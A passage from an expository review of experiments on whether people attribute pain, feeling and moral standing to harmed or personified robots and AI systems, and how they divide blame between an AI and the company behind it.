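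There is a third possibility, which Khamitov and colleagues mention. People may infer from a cruel act that whoever did it is callous, and rate him as less able to feel for that reason. A robot that kicks an old man has given some evidence that it lacks compassion. A single experiment could separate the three explanations by comparing each of the machines below with a neutral one:

| Machine | Typecasting | Dislike or anger | Inferred callousness |
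|---|---|---|---|
| Harms someone on purpose | seems to feel less | deserves less concern | seems to feel less, especially compassion and guilt |
| Does something heroic | seems to feel less | deserves more concern | seems to feel more |
| Is irritating but harmless | no change | deserves less concern | no change |

Participants would have to answer separate questions about how much an injury would hurt the machine and how much protection it deserves, because the explanations predict changes in different answers. Adding a version in which the machine causes the same harm through a fault would show whether intention matters.

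If a misdeed lowered a machine's rating for feeling by a quarter of a point, about the size of the shift in the 2009 study of the man who framed his colleague, researchers would need roughly 500 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Swiderska and Küster had between 30 and 40 people for each version.

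## Machines that are harmed: when do people see a victim?

People see so little capacity for experience in most machines that they have little sympathy for them to begin with, so a machine's wrongdoing hardly reduces it. They might feel more sympathy if somebody hurts the machine. Dyadic morality gives a reason to expect this, because a person who attacks a robot is plainly a moral agent, and anyone who sees the attack as wrong will look for a moral patient.

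*The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) tested this idea with stories about victims who seem to have no conscious mind. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot!* describes one story about Ann, a patient in a permanent vegetative state who couldn't feel pain. Some participants read that her nurse looked after her properly. Others read that the nurse unplugged her food supply every night, hoping to collect money once Ann had starved. Another story was about a mortician who violated a corpse.

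The robot in these experiments, George, could make several thousand different movements and could detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear. In one version, its caretaker, Dr. Richardson, regularly re-oiled its circuits. In the other, he regularly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel because he envied the robot's creator. People who read about the stabbing thought George was more capable of feeling pain and had more of a mind overall. People judged the starved patient and the violated corpse to have more of both, too. The smallest effect Ward and his co-authors reported was a fairly modest 0.38 standard deviations.

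Harm had the opposite effect on Sharon, an ordinary, fully conscious woman. Participants who read that her boss physically abused her rated her as less aware and less able to feel pain than did participants who read a version without the abuse.

### Filling the empty place

People normally think it wrong to hurt someone because they believe that person can feel. Ward and colleagues propose that these stories reverse the order. Readers see a nurse or caretaker being deliberately cruel, and cruelty implies a victim. The only possible victim seems unable to suffer, but readers decide that it can, at least a little. They then rate it higher for other mental capacities too, since most things that feel pain also have those. Ward told reporters that people sense that "something wrong is happening, so someone must be there to receive that wrong". His team found that accidental harm didn't have the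 same effect, which is consistent with this explanation because an accident has no wrongdoer.

People can infer a mind in this way because they can never observe one directly. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) point out that neither a person's own reports nor a measurement of his brain gives anyone else access to his mind.

Sharon is already an obvious victim, so readers have nothing to fill in. That explains why abuse didn't raise her ratings, but not why it lowered them. Ward and colleagues attribute the fall to dehumanisation, in which observers may play down a victim's mind because this makes the harm easier to accept.

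Both results could also have a more ordinary explanation. Küster and Swiderska suspect that ratings of the robot, the patient and the corpse started near the bottom of the scale and Sharon's near the top. If a disturbing story just makes people less sure of their answers, their ratings will drift towards the middle, up for George and down for Sharon. The weaker effect of accidents is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive, because an accident is also less disturbing than deliberate harm with a scalpel.

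### George again

In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated the robot experiment with 429 people and then with another 677. They suspected that George's emotional abilities had inflated the original result, so half of the participants read about a George without them. Everyone rated how far they agreed that the robot could feel pain, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

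| | Cared for | Abused |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, George shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| Experiment 1, George has no emotional abilities | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Experiment 2, George shows emotions | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| Experiment 2, George has no emotional abilities | 1.34 | 1.57 |

The abuse raised the ratings every time, and the effect was probably not a fluke. But it was small, at about 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second, based on the published test statistics. All the averages are well below 4, the midpoint, so the average reader still wasn't convinced that the robot could feel pain. The abuse mostly made people less likely to choose "strongly disagree".

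The pain ratings depended much more on how George was described than on what Richardson did to it. Describing George as able to detect and show emotions raised the ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. A George that showed emotions and was well cared for seemed more capable of pain than one that showed no emotions and was abused.

Participants also condemned the stabbing, whether or not they thought it hurt George. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), they rated it 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, and George's emotional abilities made no reliable difference. They also thought Richardson much less kind and helpful in general if he stabbed the robot than if he oiled it, by about 1.5 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second. Participants therefore inferred a good deal about the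 abuser from the story but very little about the robot. Their reaction resembles the argument of some philosophers that we should protect robots for the sake of human character.

In the original story, readers could also have seen the envied creator as the victim. Wieringa and colleagues ruled this out in their second experiment by making Richardson himself the creator, who stabs George because he is bored with maintaining it. The effect on perceived pain was no smaller, which mildly supports Ward's explanation. However, the researchers also stressed in the new story that Richardson knew he was harming the robot, which almost tells readers that it can be hurt.

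### Did the abuse also dehumanise the robot?

Ward's team had found that the stabbing raised George's mind as a whole. Wieringa and colleagues asked about 18 other capacities, including fear and planning, and found no overall change. The average moved by −0.05 points in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second. (One of their printed averages suggests a steep fall in perceived experience, from 3.35 to 2.39, but it doesn't fit their other figures and is probably a misprint for about 3.16.)

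Wieringa and colleagues explain the lack of change as two effects that cancel out. Reading about the abuse made people see more pain in George, and people who saw more pain also saw more mind. But among participants who gave the same rating for pain, those who had read about the abuse rated George's mind about 0.2 points lower. The researchers suggest that readers first respond to the robot as a victim and then, on reflection, deny it a mind to justify what happened.

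The negative effect could also be a by-product of the calculation. Suppose reading about the stabbing raises everyone's rating of George's pain by half a point, just because it brings pain to mind, and changes none of their other answers. People who read about the stabbing and rated his pain at 3 would otherwise have said 2.5. They are slightly more sceptical than people who said 3 without reading about it, so they will give lower ratings for fear, pride and joy. The analysis then shows that harm reduces how much mind people see in George, even though nobody's opinion of him has fallen. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* describes a similar split for liking: the 2022 study found that people who saw a robot in a harmful situation liked it more because they empathised with it, but a negative effect remained after accounting for empathy. That remaining effect could also be a by-product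 of the calculation.

The simplest reading of the two replications is that cruelty to a robot raises one answer, the answer about pain, by a small amount.

### A burn and a flower

Pictures of injured robots have a similar effect, even without a story. Swiderska and Küster (2018), in *Avatars in Pain*, showed people images of robotic and human-like faces with and without a wound. People saw more mind in the wounded faces. Wieringa and colleagues note that this effect was much smaller than Ward's.

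In a 2020 experiment, the same two researchers varied the injury and the wrongdoer separately. Each of the 253 participants saw one picture of a robotic or human face, either unhurt or with a burn on one side. In the picture, a hand either pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. If people need a visible wrongdoer before they see a victim, the taser should have mattered most.

The burn raised the robot's rating for pain whether the hand held a taser (from 2.19 to 2.77) or a flower (from 1.93 to 2.45). Ratings were slightly higher with the taser than with the flower, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Ward's theory can partly account for this result, because someone who offers a flower is also a moral agent, though a kind one, so every picture contained a moral agent. An experiment with no hand in the picture would have tested the theory better. Still, people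 can see directly from a burned face that something may be in pain, without reasoning about who caused the burn.

People saw less mind in Sharon when her boss abused her, but they didn't see less in the human face when it was burned. If anything, its mind ratings rose, from 4.19 to 4.42 with the taser and from 4.05 to 5.37 with the flower. So harm probably doesn't generally make conscious victims look less conscious.

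Küster and Swiderska also measured empathy, with statements such as "I could show compassion for Ann", which makes this one of the few experiments to test sympathy as well as perceived pain. The burn on the robot's face raised empathy for it by about half a point, to 3.10 with the taser and 3.28 with the flower, but people still felt more empathy for the unhurt human (4.46 and 4.17). They also thought it only slightly wrong to point a taser at the robot (3.63, where 4 is neutral), and much worse to point one at the human (2.29).

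### Helping a robot

If people infer a victim when they see a cruel act, they should infer a beneficiary when they see a kind one. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people in Japan, mostly of student age, to imagine that a relative's housework robot, HK-12, had broken down and was waving its arms aimlessly. In the scenario, either the participant or the relative then repaired the robot or only moved it to the next room.

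Readers who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure, granted it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away than those who imagined moving it. The published statistics imply a large effect on pleasure ratings, about 0.8 standard deviations, but also that the two groups had only about 54 people in total, so the true effect may well be smaller. Imagining the relative repairing HK-12 made no difference.

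This fits poorly with the idea that observers automatically complete a moral dyad, because readers could see the relative's kindness as clearly as their own. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that other people's good deeds affect readers less than other people's bad deeds do. The wording could also explain the result. Readers who successfully repaired the robot first read that "you worried about HK-12", whereas those who moved it read nothing about their feelings. Imagining that worry may have led the first group to see the robot as something worth worrying about.

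Participants in the experiment were very reluctant to hit HK-12 with a bat whatever they had read, with averages near the top of the scale in every group. Most people don't want to hit any expensive machine with a bat, so their reluctance is weak evidence of sympathy.

### Robots that seem to feel, and one that objected

George's emotional abilities mattered more than the scalpel, so one would expect signs of feeling to affect how people treat robots too. Wieringa and colleagues cite several experiments in which they did. In work by Nijssen and co-authors (2019), people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans when they attributed feelings to it. In another experiment, people hesitated more before striking a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had first read about its personal preferences and experiences. In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021)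 likewise found that changing how much mind people explicitly attributed to a robot changed how acceptable they thought it was to abuse it.

The hammer experiment is the most informative of these because participants had to act. But hesitating isn't the same as refusing, and a story can also make an object seem valuable or interesting. People might hesitate to smash a teapot, for example, after reading about its previous owner.

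Kahn and colleagues (2012) went further and let a robot object to its own treatment. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"*, 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Each child talked and played a guessing game with Robovie until an adult interrupted the robot's turn and put it in a closet, although it protested that this was unfair and that it was afraid of the dark.

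In interviews afterwards, most children said that Robovie had feelings and could be their friend. A little over half said that it was not all right to put it in the closet. Nearly all the children objected to doing this to a person, and none objected to doing it to a broom. But most also thought that people could buy and sell Robovie and needn't pay it for work. The 15-year-olds saw it as a victim less often than the younger children did.

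These reactions were much stronger than any the written stories produced. But all the children met the same talkative, protesting robot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its protest from the effect of the friendly 15 minutes before it. It's also unclear whether adults would respond the same way, because the reaction weakened with age.

The first prediction, that people feel little sympathy for machines harmed by others, therefore holds by default for adults. Sympathy increases slightly when there is a visible wrongdoer, and more when the robot shows signs of feeling, even if nobody is harming it. These experiments barely test the prediction about guilt, because nearly all the adults were onlookers with nothing to feel guilty about.

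### What could a chatbot's victimhood look like?

Much of this evidence involves machines with bodies. Richardson had sensors that could be stabbed and the burned robot had a face, but insulting a chatbot causes no visible damage. This may be one reason why people who rated real AI systems showed the most moral concern for those with bodies. A chatbot can still protest in words, as Robovie did, so if people see it as a victim, it will probably be because of what it writes.

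Replacing a chatbot is another possible harm, and people's feelings about it are easy to misread. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users had grown attached to, with GPT-5. After an outcry, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in early 2026.

Someone who mourned GPT-4o may have been mourning their own loss of a companion, a writing partner or a familiar tone of voice. People can grieve this way for a house or a cancelled television series without thinking it was wronged. Someone else may have believed that OpenAI did something terrible *to the model*. Only the second person saw the model as a moral patient, but both might sign the same petition or write that the company had killed a friend. Anger at OpenAI doesn't show which view someone held either, since customers can resent a company for their own loss.

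To tell whether users feared for GPT-4o or only missed talking to it, researchers could ask how they would feel if the model kept running somewhere they could never reach it. Only those who feared for the model should be relieved. Researchers could also ask whether it would matter to users if OpenAI deleted the model but gave them a perfect imitation.

### Do victims escape blame?

The fourth prediction was that people blame a machine less if it seems able to suffer or has been harmed. It comes from research on human wrongdoers. In *To Escape Blame, Don't Be a Hero, Be a Victim* (2011), Gray and Wegner tested whether a wrongdoer's past good deeds or past suffering would reduce the blame he got. Across three studies, people blamed him less if they knew he had suffered. Past good deeds didn't reduce blame and sometimes increased it.

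Typecasting explains both findings, since suffering casts someone as a patient and heroism casts him as an agent. The finding about heroes is more distinctive, because most people would expect good deeds to earn some credit. But both findings have other explanations. People may go easy on a victim out of pity, or because they think hardship drove him to do wrong, and they may expect better of a hero. Victims may not consistently receive less blame, either. When Robbins and colleagues asked how much blame the volunteer John would deserve for harming someone, his abusive childhood made no reliable difference.

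The experiments on harmed robots don't test the prediction, because neither George nor HK-12 does anything wrong and participants weren't asked how much blame they would deserve. The closest evidence is people's ratings of George's agency. If being a victim makes a machine look less like an agent, the abuse should have lowered these ratings. In Wieringa and colleagues' experiments, they fell by about 0.1 and 0.02 points out of 7, too little to distinguish from no change. In Ward's original experiments, people saw more agency in victims, along with more of the other mental capacities. If that carried over to blame, people would blame a mistreated machine slightly more rather than less.

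A direct test would need a machine that is both victim and culprit, such as a chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice and that users later torment. The abuse should come months after the advice, so that people can't blame the advice on the abuse. Typecasting still predicts that people will blame the chatbot less once they learn about the abuse. Comparing it with a human adviser who gave the same advice and later suffered the same abuse would show whether learning about the abuse reduces blame for a machine as much as for a person, or at all.

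## One assistant described as autonomous, sentient or both

In the experiments with Ezal and George, researchers mostly changed what someone did and measured how people then saw the machine. A more direct test for a trade-off is to give a machine more of one capacity and check whether people see less of the other. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) did this in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults. They varied autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself, which is close to agency) and sentience (which is close to experience).

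### A cool breeze and a bad afternoon

Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Seven statements and a short anecdote then described Corion as having or lacking a capacity. The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time". When a cool breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, gave up its calculations and read about wind and heat instead. The Corion without autonomy stayed off until somebody turned it on. The sentient Corion had moods and "felt intense pleasure" at the breeze, while the Corion without sentience felt nothing.

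Everyone then read the same account of Corion's working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and told it to work overtime, although its colleagues could all stop. So every version of Corion was both a possible culprit and a possible victim.

Participants rated Corion's autonomy and sentience from 0 to 100. They answered moral questions about robots and AIs in general on scales from 1 to 7. Some of these questions were about moral treatment, such as whether robots and AIs deserve respect, and others were about whether fairness considerations apply to them. Participants also said whether AI may harm people and whether they would support bans on advanced AI.

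In Experiment 1, which varied only autonomy, 254 participants rated the autonomous Corion about 30 points higher for sentience, although its description never mentioned feelings. Support for treating AIs well was also about 0.6 points higher when Corion was autonomous. In Experiment 2, which varied only sentience, 256 participants rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy. Experiments 3 and 4, with 741 and 1,451 participants, described Corion as having both capacities, only one or neither.

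The table gives the size of each increase, measured in standard deviations. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 were converted from the published test statistics.

| | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion seems to have the other capacity | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
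| Support for treating AIs well | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Two of these effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance: sentience on moral treatment in Experiment 2 (p = 0.054) and autonomy on fairness in Experiment 3 (p = 0.06).

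The first row shows that when the text didn't say whether Corion had feelings, people saw it as far more sentient if it was described as autonomous. This effect was about a fifth as large once the text specified whether it had feelings. Sentience kept a larger effect on perceived autonomy, perhaps because people barely distinguish the two. In a pilot study, participants listed free will among the capacities that make up sentience.

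The anecdote probably inflated the figure of 1.30. Corion woke up when the room cooled, so it must have detected the change. The sentience questions covered sensory perception as well as pain, so some participants may have credited the autonomous Corion with little more than the ability to sense temperature.

Pauketat and colleagues also pooled all 42 effects from the four experiments and found that sentience changed people's reactions by an average of 0.90 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for autonomy. These averages are a poor measure of moral concern. They include, for example, the effect of calling Corion autonomous on how autonomous it seemed, which was 3.20 standard deviations in Experiment 1 and mainly shows that participants had read the description. The effects on moral treatment and fairness were all between 0.14 and 0.44. Sentience still had the larger average effect when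 the researchers left out the ratings of autonomy and sentience, but the remaining outcomes included a general scale of mind that correlated at 0.84 or more with perceived sentience.

### Why autonomy should have lowered concern

Describing Corion as autonomous increased people's moral concern for AIs, whereas it should have reduced that concern if agency and moral patiency traded off in general. Describing Corion as sentient didn't make it seem less autonomous, although it should have under Varshney's rule that someone who looks more vulnerable looks less intentional.

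The strictest test compares the two versions of Corion that could feel, because concern had the most room to fall there. The published statistics imply that autonomy raised support for treating AIs well by about 0.1 standard deviations when Corion was sentient, in both Experiment 3 and Experiment 4. That increase could be due to chance, but with more than 1,000 people in these groups, even a small decrease is unlikely. When Corion couldn't feel, autonomy raised support by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Either capacity alone seems to have made people more considerate, and adding the other had little further effect.

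A defender of typecasting can reply that the descriptions changed Corion's general autonomy, not its moral agency. This reply is sound, because reading about the wind is neither morally right nor wrong, and the 2009 experiments suggested that competence alone doesn't trigger typecasting.

A second, less convincing reply is that the moral questions were about AIs in general, so people might have cared less about Corion itself when it was autonomous. When Ezal sabotaged the office, people's concern for AIs in general moved in the same direction as their concern for Ezal, though only half as much. It would be odd if autonomy made people care less about Corion but more about every other AI. Participants did rate Corion itself for sentience, and they rated it higher when it was autonomous in all three experiments that varied autonomy.

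The moral questions may not have measured sympathy, though. One statement was that physically damaging robots or AIs "without their consent" is wrong, and another was about respect. People owe respect to anyone who makes their own choices, and should ask for their consent, whether or not that person is in pain. Participants could therefore become more considerate towards autonomous machines without feeling sorry for them. Exploratory analyses by Pauketat and colleagues suggest that perceived sentience explains part of the effect, but the sentience and moral ratings came from the same people in the same sitting.

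People also grant feelings more easily to a character in a story than to a product. The sentient Corion scored 69 out of 100 for sentience in Experiment 2, far more than any real AI scored for experience in the survey by Ladak and colleagues. The experiments show what people think follows if a machine can feel or govern itself, not whether they believe any machine can.

The researchers didn't include blame among the seven outcomes they analysed, though the story would have been a good test of it. The boss blames Corion for a mistake, and participants could have said whether it deserved this. Typecasting predicts less blame for the sentient Corion, and the 2007 survey suggests more for the autonomous one.

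### More considerate and more afraid

In Experiments 1, 3 and 4, people who read about the autonomous Corion also agreed more strongly that AI may harm people, including future generations. So the same seven statements and anecdote made people both more willing to treat AIs well and more worried about them. People can evidently fear a machine and still feel moral concern for it, at least when both feelings are mild and the machine has done nothing wrong.

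Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where the description didn't mention whether Corion could act for itself. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people assumed it could and found that threatening. In the later experiments, half of those who read about a sentient Corion also read that it had no autonomy, and the effect disappeared. The researchers also mention that news coverage after the release of ChatGPT may have changed what people feared. Repeating Experiment 2 today would help distinguish between the two explanations.

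The worry didn't lead to support for bans on advanced AI. Autonomy never reliably changed that support. Sentience raised it in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4, so sentience probably has no stable effect on it.

### A computer that feels hunger

A machine can also unnerve people without seeming dangerous. For their 2012 article, Gray and Wegner filmed the robot Kaspar and asked people how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. Kaspar's lifelike face made people slightly more uneasy than its wiring did (1.77 against 1.32). People who saw more experience in the robot felt more uneasy, but how much agency they saw made no difference.

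To rule out the effect of a strange face, Gray and Wegner then gave 45 people a written description of a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. They described it as an ordinary but very powerful computer, as one that could plan ahead and control itself, or as one that felt "hunger, fear and other emotions".

| Description of the computer | Agency | Experience | Unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but very powerful | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
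| Plans and controls itself | 3.97 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 1.83 | 4.53 | 3.27 |

The difference in unease is very large, even with only about 15 people per version. Gray and Wegner's explanation is that people are used to machines that act but take it for granted that machines can't feel, and they find it unnerving when something breaks such a basic expectation. A third experiment, with 44 people, tested the reverse case, a human who lacks an expected ability. A man who couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear made readers more uneasy (2.88) than a normal man (1.88) or a man who couldn't plan or set goals (1.98).

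The choice of feelings may have contributed. Hunger is a strange feeling for a computer to have, since computers don't eat, and fear is unpleasant to think about in anyone. A machine that enjoys a cool breeze might disturb people less.

Neither study found a trade-off between perceived agency and perceived experience, but only with Corion did each capacity somewhat raise perceptions of the other, a difference that matters for typecasting. The Delta-Cray's ability to plan didn't raise its perceived experience, and its ability to feel didn't raise its perceived agency. Besides the thermometer problem, the kind of agency may explain the difference. People expect a computer to plan ahead, whereas Corion abandons its job to read about the weather, which looks like curiosity and so suggests that it has interests. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that merely gets better at long tasks won't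 seem any more sentient, but one that seems to pursue its own interests might.

Later work supports the 2012 finding with some qualifications. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) described robots to people in four online experiments. Robots described as able to feel seemed eeriest, but those described as able to plan also seemed eerier than mere tools, so agency can unsettle people too. The differences shrank when the robot worked in nursing, perhaps because people want a carer to have some feeling. In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) found that robots with human-like minds put off people who already disliked robots more than they put off technology enthusiasts.

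*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) discusses the strongest challenge to the Delta-Cray result, an analysis of many earlier studies. The analysis found that a robot's looks often matter more than what people read about its feelings. Descriptions had a negligible effect on eeriness when people also had something to look at. That would make the Delta-Cray result a poor guide to humanoid robots but still relevant to chatbots, which have no body.

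Chatbots can also talk about feelings themselves, rather than having a researcher describe them. Jang and colleagues gave 193 Korean students a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure, which presented the same painful experiences as plain facts, as something another person had told it, or as its own. When Cure's picture was a faceless robot, students felt closer to it if it passed on someone else's story than if it gave only facts (4.21 against 3.25 out of 7), but they felt less close if it claimed the pain as its own. Students who saw a photograph of a woman instead generally felt closer to Cure the deeper its disclosures were.

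This fits the idea that people recoil from a machine that claims to suffer, but the researchers didn't measure unease directly, and students didn't find the deeper disclosures more inappropriate. The peak for the robot picture also depends on a group of 31 students who remained after the researchers removed 21 others because their responses arrived in a suspicious burst.

### Unease and concern for the same machine

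*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* describes experiments in which people played games with bots. In one game, the participant alone decided how much to give the bot. People were more generous to bots that seemed able to feel, and a bot's apparent agency affected how much they trusted it. These experiments complement the Corion experiments because people were responding to a particular bot rather than to AIs in general.

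Unease and concern can therefore have the same source but may lead people to want opposite things. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and LaMDA's statements included a fear of being turned off, which it likened to dying. Jang and colleagues describe the public reaction as a mixture of fascination and deep unease. Someone who finds such a machine creepy has a reason to want it switched off, while someone who believes that it fears this has a reason to keep it running. A person who half believes it may have both reasons, so wanting the machine gone doesn't show a lack of sympathy for it.

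## A named AI with a personality: its share of the blame and the company's

In 2020 Stanford Medical Center's priority list for Covid-19 vaccines included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, though it included some administrators and remote workers. The hospital's leaders apologised and attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

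Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, took this episode as an example of how an organisation might use an AI as a scapegoat, so that people or companies get less blame as the AI gets more. Scapegoating might work better if people see a mind in the machine, because a machine that makes its own decisions seems able to have decided otherwise. Joo ran three studies to test this and to measure how much blame an AI gets when it seems to have more of a mind, which the analysis of Corion did not cover.

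### A small share for the machine

In Study 1, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one, an AI labelled photos of a man's African American friends as gorillas. In others, an AI showed violent videos to minors or put people of high status first in line for vaccines. Participants rated the AI's agency (whether it was aware of its surroundings, could plan and could make intentional decisions) and its experience (whether it could feel emotions and had a personality). Then they divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties:

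| Party | Average share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Programmer | 40.48% |
| Company | 34.83% |
| Government | 16.90% |
| AI | 7.78% |

The AI's share of the blame was small, even though the stories could make it sound like a person. The story about the photos named the AI Mia and called it "she".

Participants who saw more mind in the AI gave it more of the responsibility. On a scale from 1 to 7, each extra point for experience was associated with about 4.1 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, and each extra point for agency with only about 1.0. But when Joo averaged each participant's answers across the stories, the AI's share correlated almost as strongly with agency (0.36) as with experience (0.39). The experience questions were also a little odd because they included personality, which people can attribute to a thing, such as an old car, without believing that it feels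 anything.

Participants who saw more mind in the AI also gave the company a slightly smaller share of the blame, with correlations of −0.19 for agency and −0.23 for experience. This is consistent with scapegoating, but correlations can't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused participants to blame the company less.

### Tay likes hiking, and Tony plays the guitar

For Study 2, Joo therefore varied the AI's personality. Some participants read that a university had developed an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys reading and hiking, likes coffee, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Tay decided the order in which the university's medical workers got their vaccines. Other participants read the same story about an AI with no name or hobbies. A second story, about the censorship of important news, also came in two versions. Because of a technical fault, many of the 163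 participants judged only one of the two stories.

Participants blamed the AI more when the biography gave it a personality, rating its fault at 3.03 out of 7, compared with 2.36 without one. Their liking for the AI, trust in it and sense of threat from it were each about the same in both versions, which hints that people can blame an AI more without feeling more hostile towards it.

However, participants did not blame anyone else less. In this study they rated each party separately, so they could assign each one as much fault as they liked. The programmer, the company and the government all got slightly higher ratings when the AI had a personality, though chance could explain those increases.

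In Study 3, Joo went back to having participants divide up 100% of the blame. The 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old girl. Joo also described the people involved, so that the AI wasn't the only character in the story. A company called Videy funded the AI, a programmer called Hana developed it, and an AI management team at Videy shared the final decisions with the algorithm. In one version, the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, is aware of his situation and can make intentional decisions.

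| Party | AI without a personality | Tony |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.82% | 10.20% |
| AI management team | 31.02% | 30.14% |
| Programmer | 22.54% | 25.37% |
| Company | 29.46% | 23.20% |
| Government | 11.16% | 11.10% |

The AI's share nearly doubled, and the company's fell by more than six points. Joo counts both changes as significant based on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The p-values were 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company. The usual two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 for each, which most psychologists wouldn't count as significant.

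A one-tailed test is easier to defend for the AI than for the humans, because Joo had predicted from the start that the AI's blame would rise. Joo had also predicted that some human party's blame would fall, but not which one's. Study 1 then suggested it would be the company's, but Joo still tested four human parties in Study 3, and testing more parties makes it more likely that one will show a fall by chance.

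Participants also varied widely in how much blame they gave Tony. The standard deviation was 13.49 points, larger than the average of 10.20%, so most participants probably gave him very little and a few gave him a great deal.

### How percentages can create a scapegoat

Joo found that participants blamed the company less only when they had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties. This result is suspect because shares of a fixed total can fall even when nobody has changed their mind about the company. If the AI's share rises by four points, the other shares must fall by four points in total.

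Study 2 makes it possible to see this happen. Its participants rated fault freely, but their average ratings are easy to convert into shares. Subtract 1 from each rating, so that "not at all" counts as zero, and divide by the total:

| | Fault, no personality | Fault, personality | Share, no personality | Share, personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
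| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 27.2% | 25.7% |

When the AI has a personality, all three human parties get higher blame ratings but smaller shares of the blame. Participants blamed people at least as much as they did when the AI had no personality, so the smaller shares in the last two columns don't mean that the AI took blame off them.

But if participants in Study 3 had only made room for Tony by shrinking every other share in proportion, the company's share would have dropped from 29.46% to about 28.1%. It dropped to 23.20%, while the programmer's share rose. Either some participants shifted blame away from the company, or the two groups differed by chance, and with about 50 people in each group it is hard to tell which. Joo advises caution for much the same reasons and describes the result as an initial indication. Participants still assigned the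 company more than twice as much responsibility as Tony.

An experiment could easily settle this. Everyone would read the story about Videy, then half would divide 100% of the blame among the parties and half would rate each party freely. If the company's free ratings also fell when the AI had a personality, that would be scapegoating.

The best evidence so far from free ratings is in *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023), which found that people did not blame humans any less when a robot was involved. In the first study, 145 people read about accidents in places such as factories and hospitals. In one, a metal rod on a production line impaled a worker's shoulder. Participants read that either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" was moving the rod, and the story was otherwise the same. They blamed the robot more than the machine, by 0.29 points out of 7,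 but blamed the manager in charge of safety about equally in both versions (a difference of 0.03).

### Which dimension carries the blame?

We can't tell from Joo's experiments whether the AI got more blame because it seemed to have more agency or more experience. Tay's biography raised his ratings from 2.88 to 3.69 for agency and from 1.48 to 2.06 for experience. Tony's also raised both, as expected from a biography that described intentional decisions and a love of the guitar.

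The correlations in Study 1 suggest that Tony's share of the responsibility rose mostly because readers attributed more experience to him. He scored 0.74 points higher for agency than the AI without a personality, and 0.98 points higher for experience. At the rates from Study 1, the extra agency should have added about 0.7 percentage points to his share and the extra experience about 4.0. The total is close to the 4.4 points he actually gained. But this calculation assumes that the correlations in Study 1 reflect cause and effect, which is in doubt. A name and a hobby might also increase the AI's share simply by turning an anonymous program into a character whom readers remember when they assign blame.

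Dawtry and Callan came to the opposite conclusion. Calling a machine an "autonomous robot" raised its agency ratings by about 0.3 points, and participants who saw more agency in a machine blamed it more. Their second study, with 143 people, also measured experience. Each extra point of agency went with 0.54 more points of blame, while experience made almost no difference (0.05) after accounting for agency. But participants gave both the robots and the machines almost no experience, and ratings that barely vary can't explain much. The result shows that people will blame something they regard as unfeeling, but not whether they would blame it more if it seemed to feel.

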